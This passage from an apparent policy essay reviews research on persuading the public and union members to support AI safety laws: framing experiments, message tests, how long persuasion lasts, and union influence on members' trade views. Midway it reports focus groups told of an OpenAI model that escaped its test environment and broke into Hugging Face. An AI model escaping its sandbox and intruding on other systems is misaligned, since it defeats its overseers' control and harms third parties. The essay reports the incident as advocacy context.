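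The frightening article had a clearer advantage on Johanna's question about a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more fear were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hope were less likely to. This agrees with the survey evidence that worry matters more to support for limits on AI than to support for milder rules.

People were also more likely to support the regulator if they thought that regulation would work. They found the frightening article less credible than the others, which may have weakened its effect. These results fit John Sherman's view that the task is to persuade people that they can make a difference. But Johanna did not randomly assign people's beliefs about whether regulation works, and those who already liked the idea of a regulator may have been more inclined to think it would be effective. If so, telling a sceptical audience about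 successful rules might achieve little.

Both the hopeful and the frightening article made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. Battiston and colleagues showed in their petition experiment that such intentions are a poor guide to action.

Johanna acknowledges the study's other weaknesses. It was a first experiment, done over one summer, and it tested many things without firm hypotheses, so some of the findings are more likely to be flukes. It used only one article for each tone, so an apparent effect of fear or hope might come from something else in the text. The most reliable finding is that all three articles raised support for a regulator, because that didn't depend on which tone people read.

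### Beliefs move further than policy views

Teaching people about a technology can change what they believe about it but barely change their views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this with 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text on how AI could save energy, others read about AI's electricity use and carbon emissions, and a control group read neither. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

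The unfavourable text lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, but raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by only 5 points, from a control group average of 42. The favourable text raised the ratings by 21 points and lowered support for the rules by 4 points, though the drop in support was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). Among the favourable versions, only the one that the researchers attributed to a news outlet lowered support by a statistically significant amount, 6 points.

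In both directions, beliefs moved about five times as far as views on regulation. The subject was energy use, so the ratio may differ for existential risk or job losses. But if a workshop's feedback forms show a sharp rise in worry, support for a bill probably won't rise as much. AI companies can also send favourable messages, and the experiment suggests these might cancel some of the gain.

On a scale from 0 to 100, readers of both texts rated themselves 4 to 5 points less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. Perhaps they had not realised that AI could both use energy and save it. A good lesson may leave people feeling less informed, which is awkward for organisers who want them to speak confidently to a legislator.

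Earlier research on automation gives mixed results. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) summarises two sets of experiments from 2022. Zhang told people about the risk that automation posed to jobs, in some cases their own, and this changed their factual beliefs about the risk but not the policies they wanted. Gallego and colleagues found that information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. Advocates of an AI slowdown may find that encouraging, though participants were thinking about jobs rather than catastrophe.

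Information may have little effect on policy views because people also judge whether the present rules are good enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers about European Union rules, reports that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the rules, but this awareness did not directly lead to support for legal requirements. People's views on whether the EU's current regulation was appropriate predicted their support much better. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a workshop should explain what the law already requires and what it leaves out, as well as what could go wrong with AI.

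People can hear the case against AI regulation and still support it. In the University of Maryland survey, majorities of both parties backed five AI proposals after receiving a briefing and arguments on both sides. Experts from each side checked the material for balance, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The result describes opinion after the briefing, so it cannot show how much the briefing changed people's views. Still, it gives teachers some reason to present the opposing arguments, as Kestin did at Harvard, because people who have already heard them may be less easily swayed by an industry advertisement.

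### Trying AI instead of reading about it

Many classes on AI let people use it, which may work against a lesson about its dangers. In July 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, Haslberger and colleagues tested the effect of using AI. They gave three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, to 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

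The people who used it were more positive about AI afterward. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to people like them and to think its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to say the government should limit some forms of it. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs, even though they had just watched software do office work.

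Yet they became more supportive of government help for workers, especially training for anyone who wants to improve their skills, and placed themselves further to the left politically. The researchers attribute this to people expecting to benefit from AI themselves but worrying about others who might not. Support for training rose among men but did not change among women.

The same experience increased support for one kind of government action and reduced it for another. A practical session with a chatbot might therefore help a union that wants retraining for its members, but it could be counterproductive for advocates of AI safety policy unless it also shows what goes wrong.

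The experiment is now more useful as a historical record than as a forecast. ChatGPT in 2023 was far weaker than the systems of late 2026, and about 70% of the participants were occasional users at most. Someone who now sees AI do most of their job may feel less positive about it. The sample also left out everyone who had refused to open an account, who may have the strongest objections.

### How long the effects last

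A bill can take months or years to become law, but all the studies of AI messages described above measured opinion in the same session as the lesson. Evidence on how long persuasion lasts has to come from experiments on other subjects.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

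Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The larger figure suggests that one conversation can change many people's minds if it stays on the subject, which is encouraging for anyone planning a workshop. But the researchers measured the change immediately after the conversation, as in the AI experiments. They also chose basic income because few people had firm opinions about it, so they expected views to shift easily.

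A smaller test within the same project did include a follow-up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. About 60% of the effect therefore remained, although both estimates are uncertain enough that the true decline could be much larger or close to zero.

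The effect of the quiet persuasion may also have faded in the basic income results. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.034 in the whole sample. Velez and colleagues warn against treating these comparisons as causal, because people who often talk to a chatbot about money may differ from those who don't.

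*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which chatbots tried to strengthen some people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy and weaken other people's. The chatbots made people less confident in their political beliefs, and this effect also lasted for up to three weeks. There was no evidence that they could make anyone more confident.

That is a problem for the proposal because independent safety standards for AI are already so popular that a workshop on them would mainly have to make supporters more committed, and this experiment suggests that doing so may be harder than raising doubts. The Harvard audience did become more confident in its estimates of the risk, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, but nobody knows whether that lasted beyond the evening. Researchers who study doorstep canvassing have followed up with people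 months later, and a study of AI workshops could do the same.

The basic income experiment also shows how much persuasion depends on reaching people. Over eight weeks, 40% of the people in the quiet persuasion group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the site to create more openings. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open discussion.

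Members might pay more attention to a union representative they know than to a chatbot. But the results suggest that one meeting devoted to AI could build more support than a sentence about it in every newsletter. The effect across the union would depend on attendance. If one member in twenty came and support for a policy rose by 21 points among them, support across the whole union would rise by about one point.

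### The people whom researchers have not tested

None of these researchers reported separate results for union members. Some participants in the online experiments presumably belonged to unions, but they read alone, on a screen and usually for money. At Harvard, half of the matched audience worked outside universities, though the organisers had advertised mainly to the university and a bookshop's mailing list. There is even less evidence about people who rarely use computers, workers who speak little English and residents of towns where companies want to build data centres.

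These groups might respond more strongly than the volunteers did. A warehouse worker who, like the Harvard newcomers, has heard little about AI would hear the lesson among colleagues who could keep discussing it afterwards. But the worker might just as easily decide that worrying about extinction is a distraction from next month's shifts, and the colleagues might agree. The existing experiments can't settle this, because none taught people in a group that would keep meeting.

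A good trial would be fairly simple to run. One model is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Substantial changes in the group's average opinions are not unusual, and participants also tend to learn more about the subject.

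The method has already been used on AI policy, with control groups. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 event in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. The law covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing, so the event did not test opinion on AI safety policy. Organisers could use the same format for a testing bill.

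A union could offer a class on AI risk to more members than it can teach at once and draw lots to decide who goes first. Those still waiting would serve as the control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, the union would need about 390 members in each group. An effect half that size would require about 1,570. Teaching 390 members would take about twenty sessions of twenty people. If the union drew lots by branch instead of by person, it would need more members, and so more sessions, because members of the same branch tend to think alike. The control group would have to wait at least three months for the class, so that researchers could survey both groups again on whether they support a specific bill and how they rank it against pay or healthcare.

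## Which risks to teach first

Advocates disagree about which AI risks to teach first. Some would start with jobs and children, because people already worry about both, and bring in catastrophe later. Others would start by saying that AI might kill everyone, because they believe it and because a law that people demanded for other reasons might not address that danger.

John Sherman talks about other risks first, although extinction is his main worry. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told Transformer. Alex McCoy of Humans First calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms" that will bring people to protests. He sees the underlying problem as unaccountable billionaires gathering power. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky instead lead with extinction in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

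### The October 2025 message test

The most direct evidence for starting with jobs and children comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

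The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks, so this method makes them choose. Each question displayed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions and so saw 60 messages, which means that each of the 18 came up about 3.3 times per person (60 ÷ 18). The simplest way to score a message is:

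score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose a carpenter sees a message about layoffs four times, picks it as best three times and never picks it as worst. Its score is (3 − 0) ÷ 4, or 0.75. If the carpenter sees a message about extinction three times and picks it as best once and as worst twice, its score is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33. Scores range from −1 to 1. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample, which is enough to rank the themes unless their scores are close.

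Each question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores across all messages must average about zero. One theme will therefore rank first and another last, whether all six would prompt people to make a phone call or none would. The test shows that people found the messages about jobs more compelling than those about extinction, but not that the extinction messages had no effect. The paper nevertheless calls the extinction theme "ineffective".

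The test also relied on people's predictions about themselves. In Battiston and colleagues' petition experiment, far more people promised to sign than actually signed. Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask about any particular law either, so a respondent who chose a message about layoffs may have wanted severance pay, safety tests or neither.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which was zero without it. Three different messages about extinction might have done better or worse. The paper's summary ranks existential risk last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

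The researchers work in advocacy and communications. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, one is at the communications agency Blue State, and one is at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for a free messaging service for the field, fairly describes their work as a single report arguing for one strategy. They may well be right, but a repeat of the work by researchers with no strategy to recommend would be more persuasive.

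Social Change Lab's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed a different kind of test, in which each group would see a different harm and the lab would measure real actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions. In the lab's March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults, extinction again came last, with 14 points out of 100 for willingness to act. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100, while job losses scored only 58. Jobs might not have come first in Trippenbach and colleagues' study if it had included an environmental theme.

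Messages about extinction may also be more persuasive when people have time to think. For Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, British respondents listened to recordings of five messages and turned a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment. They rated each message again after it ended.

| Message | Dial after ten seconds | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Require consent and payment for creators' work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
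| Give an independent regulator legal powers | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Give workers and unions a say | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Keep AI under human control in the long term | 53.9 | 70.4 |
| Promote innovation with clear rules | 62.5 | 67.1 |

The long-term message started eight points behind the workers' message and finished less than two behind. An online advertisement has to work in seconds, but a class lasts an hour, so the second column is a better guide for teachers. The long-term message was milder than "everyone dies", though. In Diffusion's focus groups, some people flatly rejected talk of losing control. One called it "scaremongering", and another said that anyone could just pull the plug out. An instructor, unlike a poster, can answer that objection on the spot.

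### Why the extinction messages did badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, such as the progress of an AI system that keeps improving itself. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from work on other subjects and had no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

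The first explanation fits the paper's own results poorly. A fear of thinking about death should have hurt messages about weapons of mass destruction and children as well as those about existential risk. Yet the weapons messages beat the ones about existential risk. The children theme was among the most effective, even though focus groups discussing children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

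Later polls also count against the paper's suggestion that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. In September 2026, 63% of Americans told pollsters for Politico that AI might destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says more cautiously that they see at least a moderate risk. That is weaker than the terror in the headline of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), but it still shows a willingness to consider the idea. Most people in that month's Quinnipiac University Poll were also concerned that AI might destroy humanity.

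The idea was not new to people in October 2025 either. A YouGov survey for Yahoo began two days after the message test ended, and Android Central reported the result under the headline *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. YouGov also found that concern about AI ending the human race rose after March 2025, while the share of Americans who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

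However, few people who believe AI is dangerous make it a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, which ended on 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, only about 2% did both. AI was a top issue for only slightly more of those who thought extinction likely, roughly 7% compared with 5% of everyone else.

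That might be because these voters avoid thinking about death or feel that nothing can be done. A poor grasp of exponential growth can't explain it, because they already accept the danger, but it may help explain why other people don't accept it. In the October 2025 YouGov survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving without ever surpassing human intelligence.

The lack of a personal connection has more evidence behind it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those that gave statistics. Readers also found the stories about individuals more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference in concern.

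A real incident may make catastrophe seem more plausible too. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the firm held in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

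Engagious ran these as focus groups and did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other. The second script also included an admission that the subject sounded like Hollywood, which may have helped. Still, the result suggests a reason the October 2025 ranking may be out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the 1983 television film *The Day After* could change minds about nuclear war because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Their own respondents had no comparable example of AI escaping control. An instructor can now describe one, although nobody died in it and it falls far short of showing that extinction is likely.

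### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present-day harms

Some critics want advocates not to mention extinction at all. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They worry that because attention is limited, speculation about superintelligence makes people less concerned about biased software or deepfakes. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis.

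In experiments with news headlines, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that extinction warnings reduce concern about AI's immediate harms, though one result pointed that way. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

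*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments on individuals' worry don't show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present-day harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judges the claim of political distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held up or grown alongside talk of extinction. That is reassuring, but attention to present-day harms might have grown faster without such talk.

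Union members can worry about layoffs and extinction at once, but a union committee with one lobbying day may have to choose between a bill on layoff notices and a bill on AI testing. Survey answers about headlines don't show what the committee would lose by choosing the testing bill.

### From layoffs to safety tests

Advocates who teach people about job losses first need that concern to carry over to AI safety policy. There is good reason to doubt that it will, because someone alarmed about layoffs may want severance pay, which testing AI for dangerous capabilities doesn't provide.

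People who worry about losing jobs to AI mostly ask for economic help. In an online deliberation reported by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, participants agreed that a company replacing people with AI should at least help them retrain or give them fair severance. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79% of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. According to The Argument, voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. These policies are reasonable responses to unemployment, but they wouldn't stop a company from releasing an unsafe model.

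Concern about jobs may not always lead to political action. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat to their own work with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme in the message test may therefore be a weaker way to start a campaign than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues think concern can spread from one policy to another if campaigners work at it. They compare AI to the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political agenda. Their main example is public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, which they think could lead to mandatory tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. All of these could later apply to catastrophic risks. They also warn that such a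 campaign might win age limits for chatbots and go no further.

Their example concerns children, and the argument is harder to make for jobs. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm has malfunctioned, and a test might catch the fault before release. But software that replaces a payroll clerk is working as its maker intended, so it could pass every safety test and the clerk could still lose the job, perhaps sooner, since employers may prefer certified software. For advocates of testing, harm to children therefore seems a better issue to start with than layoffs, even though jobs scored higher. Child safety tests would not detect whether a model could help build a biological weapon, but they would require auditors and legal powers that a later law could extend to that risk.

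Job loss is more closely linked to slowing AI development, which might delay both layoffs and more dangerous systems. But a slowdown is also a much less popular policy, with only 38% support in Short and Casper's survey.

People who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others. Clearer Thinking found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in people's concern about 16 AI problems, so someone worried about job losses is more likely to worry about superintelligence too. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks formed two distinct factors, although distinct factors can still be correlated. Neither result shows that making someone more worried about jobs would make them more worried about catastrophe, because a general distrust of AI could produce both worries.

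Engagious recommends that speakers start with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, move on to the Hugging Face incident and then future catastrophe, and end with specific measures, including federal testing and incident reports. The firm found that this sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies. But nobody heard the same material in a different order, so the groups can't show that jobs have to come first. The measures were popular even with participants who did not fear a catastrophe, so they may have mattered more than the material that came before them.

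### Honesty about the main concern

Suppose an instructor who mainly fears human extinction spends an hour teaching warehouse workers about AI layoffs, then asks them to support a bill requiring AI safety testing. The workers may agree because they think the bill will protect their jobs. The instructor would then have misled them, even if everything in the lesson was true.

Hiding a speaker's real priorities is wrong, and it could also damage trust if people found out. Richard Ngo, a researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, complained that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the AI safety community's "stated motivations". A union that learned its guest speaker's real priorities from a newspaper would have good reason not to invite another speaker.

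The usual reply is that the same policies can address different concerns. Incident reports can cover a chatbot that endangers a child as well as a model that escapes its test environment, and an independent auditor can check for both. A parent worried about child safety and an instructor worried about extinction can honestly support the same bill. McCoy goes further and argues that they share an opponent, since both object to a few companies making decisions for everyone.

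That reply works only if the bill addresses the listener's concern. The testing bill does nothing about layoffs at the warehouse, so the instructor there could support a separate bill on layoff notices or say plainly that the testing bill won't save anyone's job.

Instructors who worry most about extinction can be honest about that and still teach another risk first. One could say in the first minute, "I worry most about losing control of these systems, but I know many of you are worried about your jobs, so we'll start there." Some listeners might dismiss the speaker as a crank, and no experiment has measured how many would. A union official who thinks extinction is far-fetched should be equally honest, and should not have to recite fears they don't share.

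### Alarm, despair and violence

Frightening people without giving them anything useful to do may lead them to give up. The communication scholar Kim Witte's model of fear appeals predicts that people act on a threat when they think it is serious and believe that a response will work. If they see the threat but no workable response, they try to control their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

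Diffusion found a similar pattern among 48 British focus group participants. Its researchers sorted people by whether they thought institutional action on AI was still possible, and traced 282 chains of reasoning from the things people mentioned to the values at stake. Talk of machines "outrunning us" was associated with dread, exhaustion and giving up, a pattern Diffusion calls the "resignation sink", while talk of the rich and powerful, and of an industry that writes its own rules, was associated with demands for action. The study was small and had no random assignment, so it may only show that people who had already lost hope talked about AI differently.

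Others fear that alarm could lead to violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. Transformer reported the suspect had written online about existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages over about two years in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a campaign group. Officers reportedly found a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

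These reports do not establish that anyone's warnings caused the attack. Many people have read the same arguments without hurting anyone, and posting in a public forum does not make someone a representative of the group that runs it. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, and they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. Transformer suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a coalition that could turn anger into political action. It noted that decades of climate activism had not produced the violence one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. The comparison is encouraging, but one attack and one other movement don't show that organising prevents violence.

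Teaching about jobs first would not remove the danger. Transformer found that people in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many of those who celebrated it online were outsiders angry at rich executives. That makes Diffusion's advice to name a villain, such as "billionaire tech CEOs", riskier than it looks from its message scores alone. A speaker can criticise a company's decisions and the laws that permit them without inviting hatred of the people who run it.

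One advocate has already lost a job over careless language. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired Sherman to lead public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

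A class that covers extinction should therefore leave time for what people can lawfully do about it, such as questioning a candidate, writing to a legislator about a specific bill or bringing a motion to the next union meeting. The instructor should also explain what the bill would change, since Johanna's experiment linked support for a regulator to the belief that it would work.

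## How unions teach members about AI, and whether unions change members' views

American unions have begun to teach members about AI, but mostly how to use it or bargain over it, and rarely how it might cause a catastrophe. The best evidence on whether unions could win members over to AI safety policy comes from disputes about foreign trade, where two studies found that unions shifted members' opinions on trade. Larger studies that follow people as they join a union find little change in their overall politics.

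### From the national office to the workplace

National union staff usually write the educational materials and train local officers and stewards. The stewards, who represent their fellow members in disputes with managers, then raise the subject in courses, at meetings and while preparing for contract talks. Finally, the union asks members to act, for instance by attending a hearing or calling a legislator.

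Suppose a hospital union wants its members to support a bill that would make AI developers report safety incidents. National staff write a two-page briefing, and a nurse who is a union steward takes a one-day course on it. When the hospital brings in software that flags patients at risk of infection, colleagues ask the nurse what happens if it makes a mistake. The nurse explains how to report errors at the hospital and adds that their state doesn't require the companies building the most powerful AI models to report safety incidents. Before the legislature votes, the union texts every member their state senator's phone number.

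Colleagues already take their problems to the nurse, who will still be on the ward next month when someone thinks of an objection to the bill. A leaflet about it would come once, from a stranger, and have no connection with the ward.

Stewards may also fail to pass the full message on to members. A steward with a backlog of grievances may never read the briefing, and one who thinks human extinction is science fiction will probably not mention it.

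### What the programmes teach

In October 2025, the AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI, which included guiding principles and "a nationwide education and mobilization program", according to its announcement. The federation tied the initiative to a task force it had created that summer to press for state and local AI laws, so members who take part have a way to act on their concern.

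The lessons are probably about work. The AFL-CIO's *Principles to Protect Workers* (2025) call for workers to have a say in how companies research, develop and introduce AI, and for penalties that make employers "think twice". This is mainly worker protection policy, although the federation often calls it "AI safety". Chrissy Lynch, who co-chairs the task force, described a future that workers should fear, with brutal production quotas set by algorithms, robots that threaten careers and employers who violate workers' privacy. A member who hears a union leader call for strong AI safety laws may therefore think of limits on surveillance, while an AI safety researcher would think of tests for dangerous capabilities.

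The other co-chair, Lorena Gonzalez of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that unregulated AI poses "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". She gave this as a reason to protect working people from technology companies, though people who fear extinction from AI use similar language. Her statement shows that a senior union leader is willing to talk about AI in these terms, but not that stewards are teaching members how an AI system might escape human control.

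The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has published much more about its training. In July 2025 it announced the National Academy for AI Instruction with three AI companies and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers. The AFT put the budget at $23 million and promised free training to all 1.8 million members, starting with those who teach in schools. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, about a tenth of US teachers. If it meets that target, the budget will come to less than $60 per teacher, which might pay for a workshop or an online course but not for months of instruction.

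Microsoft and OpenAI provide almost all the money. Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million over five years and Anthropic has offered $500,000, according to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025). OpenAI pledged $8 million in cash and $2 million in engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, first discussed a partnership with Microsoft in 2023 and later approached OpenAI so that training sessions could use any company's tools. Microsoft also gave $325,000 to the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union. This funding raises doubt about how freely instructors can criticise the funders' products.

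The academy mainly teaches people to use AI. Share My Lesson's *National Academy for AI Instruction*, a page on the AFT's website for teaching materials, promises practical skills, ways to save time and "honest guidance about the risks", so that teachers can protect their students. In June 2026 Weingarten told education journalists that the academy aimed to be neither a "cheerleader" for AI nor a "detractor", according to Share My Lesson's *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?*. A teacher could complete this kind of training without hearing about independent audits of AI developers or the risk of human extinction. Hands-on workshops might even make some teachers less keen on limiting AI, since using ChatGPT had that effect in Haslberger and colleagues' British experiment.

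Outside the academy, the AFT's leaders send a more cautious message. The summary of AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), a September column, urges officials to "make safety as important as innovation". The union has also negotiated protections with the companies that fund its academy. Earlier that month, AFT (2026) announced that it had agreed a standard for AI in schools with Microsoft, including legally enforceable protections. In November, AFT (2026) announced a binding agreement with Anthropic on safety, privacy and transparency, which it said would apply in thousands of schools. "Safety" here mostly concerns students, families and school staff. The agreements show that a union can win protections by bargaining when legislators have not acted, but a contract for schools does not cover what a developer does in its own lab.

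University labour centres, which run courses for unions, concentrate on bargaining. The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, has compiled an inventory of union contract clauses on technology that negotiators can adapt. In 2021, Britain's national union federation, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), published *When AI Is the Boss*, a guide for workplace representatives. It covers software that helps to hire, monitor and manage staff, and what representatives can ask employers about it. Representatives who have learned to ask who checked a piece of software, and what happens when it fails, have had some practice for a debate about testing powerful models. Neither the inventory nor the guide focuses on catastrophic risk.

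None of these programmes appears to have published a test of whether it changed members' opinions about AI. The academy's main target is the number of teachers trained, which measures only the first of the six steps from holding a workshop to passing a law.

### Car workers, dockers and foreign trade

Union members often agree with their union, either because it persuaded them or because they already agreed when they joined. Researchers who study trade policy have tried to separate these explanations. It helps that American unions have taken different positions on trade and that at least one has reversed its position.

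Kim and Margalit (2016), in *Informed Preferences?*, surveyed more than 4,000 American workers in 12 industries, with sizable groups of union members and non-members in each. They asked members which union they belonged to, how much it told them about policy issues and whether they knew its position. They also gave each union a "protectionism score" based on its lobbying and official statements about trade bills.

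The more protectionist a union was, the more likely it was to discuss trade with its members. Members of protectionist unions were also more likely to know their union's position and to describe it correctly. Members' opinions on trade tracked how protectionist their union was, but the opinions of non-union workers in the same industry did not. If the industry had shaped these opinions, non-union workers should have shown the same pattern.

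Kim and Margalit then checked whether people had picked a union whose views they liked. About half of American states have "right-to-work" laws, which forbid unions to make paying dues a condition of employment. Membership is more of a personal choice in those states, so if choice explained the agreement between unions and members, it should have been stronger there. The researchers found no systematic difference. They estimated that people's choice to join accounted for at most a quarter of the apparent union effect, according to the abstract of *Informed Preferences?*.

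The test is clever but not conclusive, because workers in every state can choose whether to take a job in a unionised factory. The sample of a few thousand people, divided by union membership and type of state, may also be too small to show a modest difference.

Kim and Margalit's most persuasive evidence comes from the United Auto Workers (UAW), which for years opposed a trade agreement with South Korea, arguing that it threatened tens of thousands of American jobs. After negotiators changed the agreement, the union endorsed it and said it would protect existing car jobs and create more. Union members in the car industry had been significantly more protectionist than non-members before the switch. Afterward, members' support for trade restrictions fell significantly, while the researchers found no such change among non-members in the industry. Workers who joined before the switch could hardly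 have chosen the union for its new position.

The agreement had also changed, so members may have responded to its better terms rather than to the union's endorsement. But non-members in the same industry also stood to benefit from those terms, and their views did not shift in the same way. Perhaps only members heard about the changes, because the union told them. In that case the union would still have influenced its members, but by informing them and not simply by telling them whom to follow.

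Ahlquist, Clayton and Levi (2014), in *Provoking Preferences*, studied the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents dockworkers on the American West Coast. These workers have gained from growing trade, since more cargo means more work, yet their union loudly opposes trade liberalisation. The researchers traced the union's position over several decades, surveyed people affiliated with it about trade, and compared their answers with those of similar non-members. They concluded that union membership affected the opinions members expressed. Standard theories of trade, which predict people's opinions from what they stand to gain, did not easily explain the results.

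The comparison may have missed differences in upbringing, since a dockworker from a family of union activists might have opposed free trade before starting work on the docks. The dockworkers' case is therefore weaker evidence of causation than the car workers' change of mind. But it is more relevant to AI safety, because it suggests that members can adopt a union's position even when it conflicts with their financial interests.

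### Studies that follow people into unions

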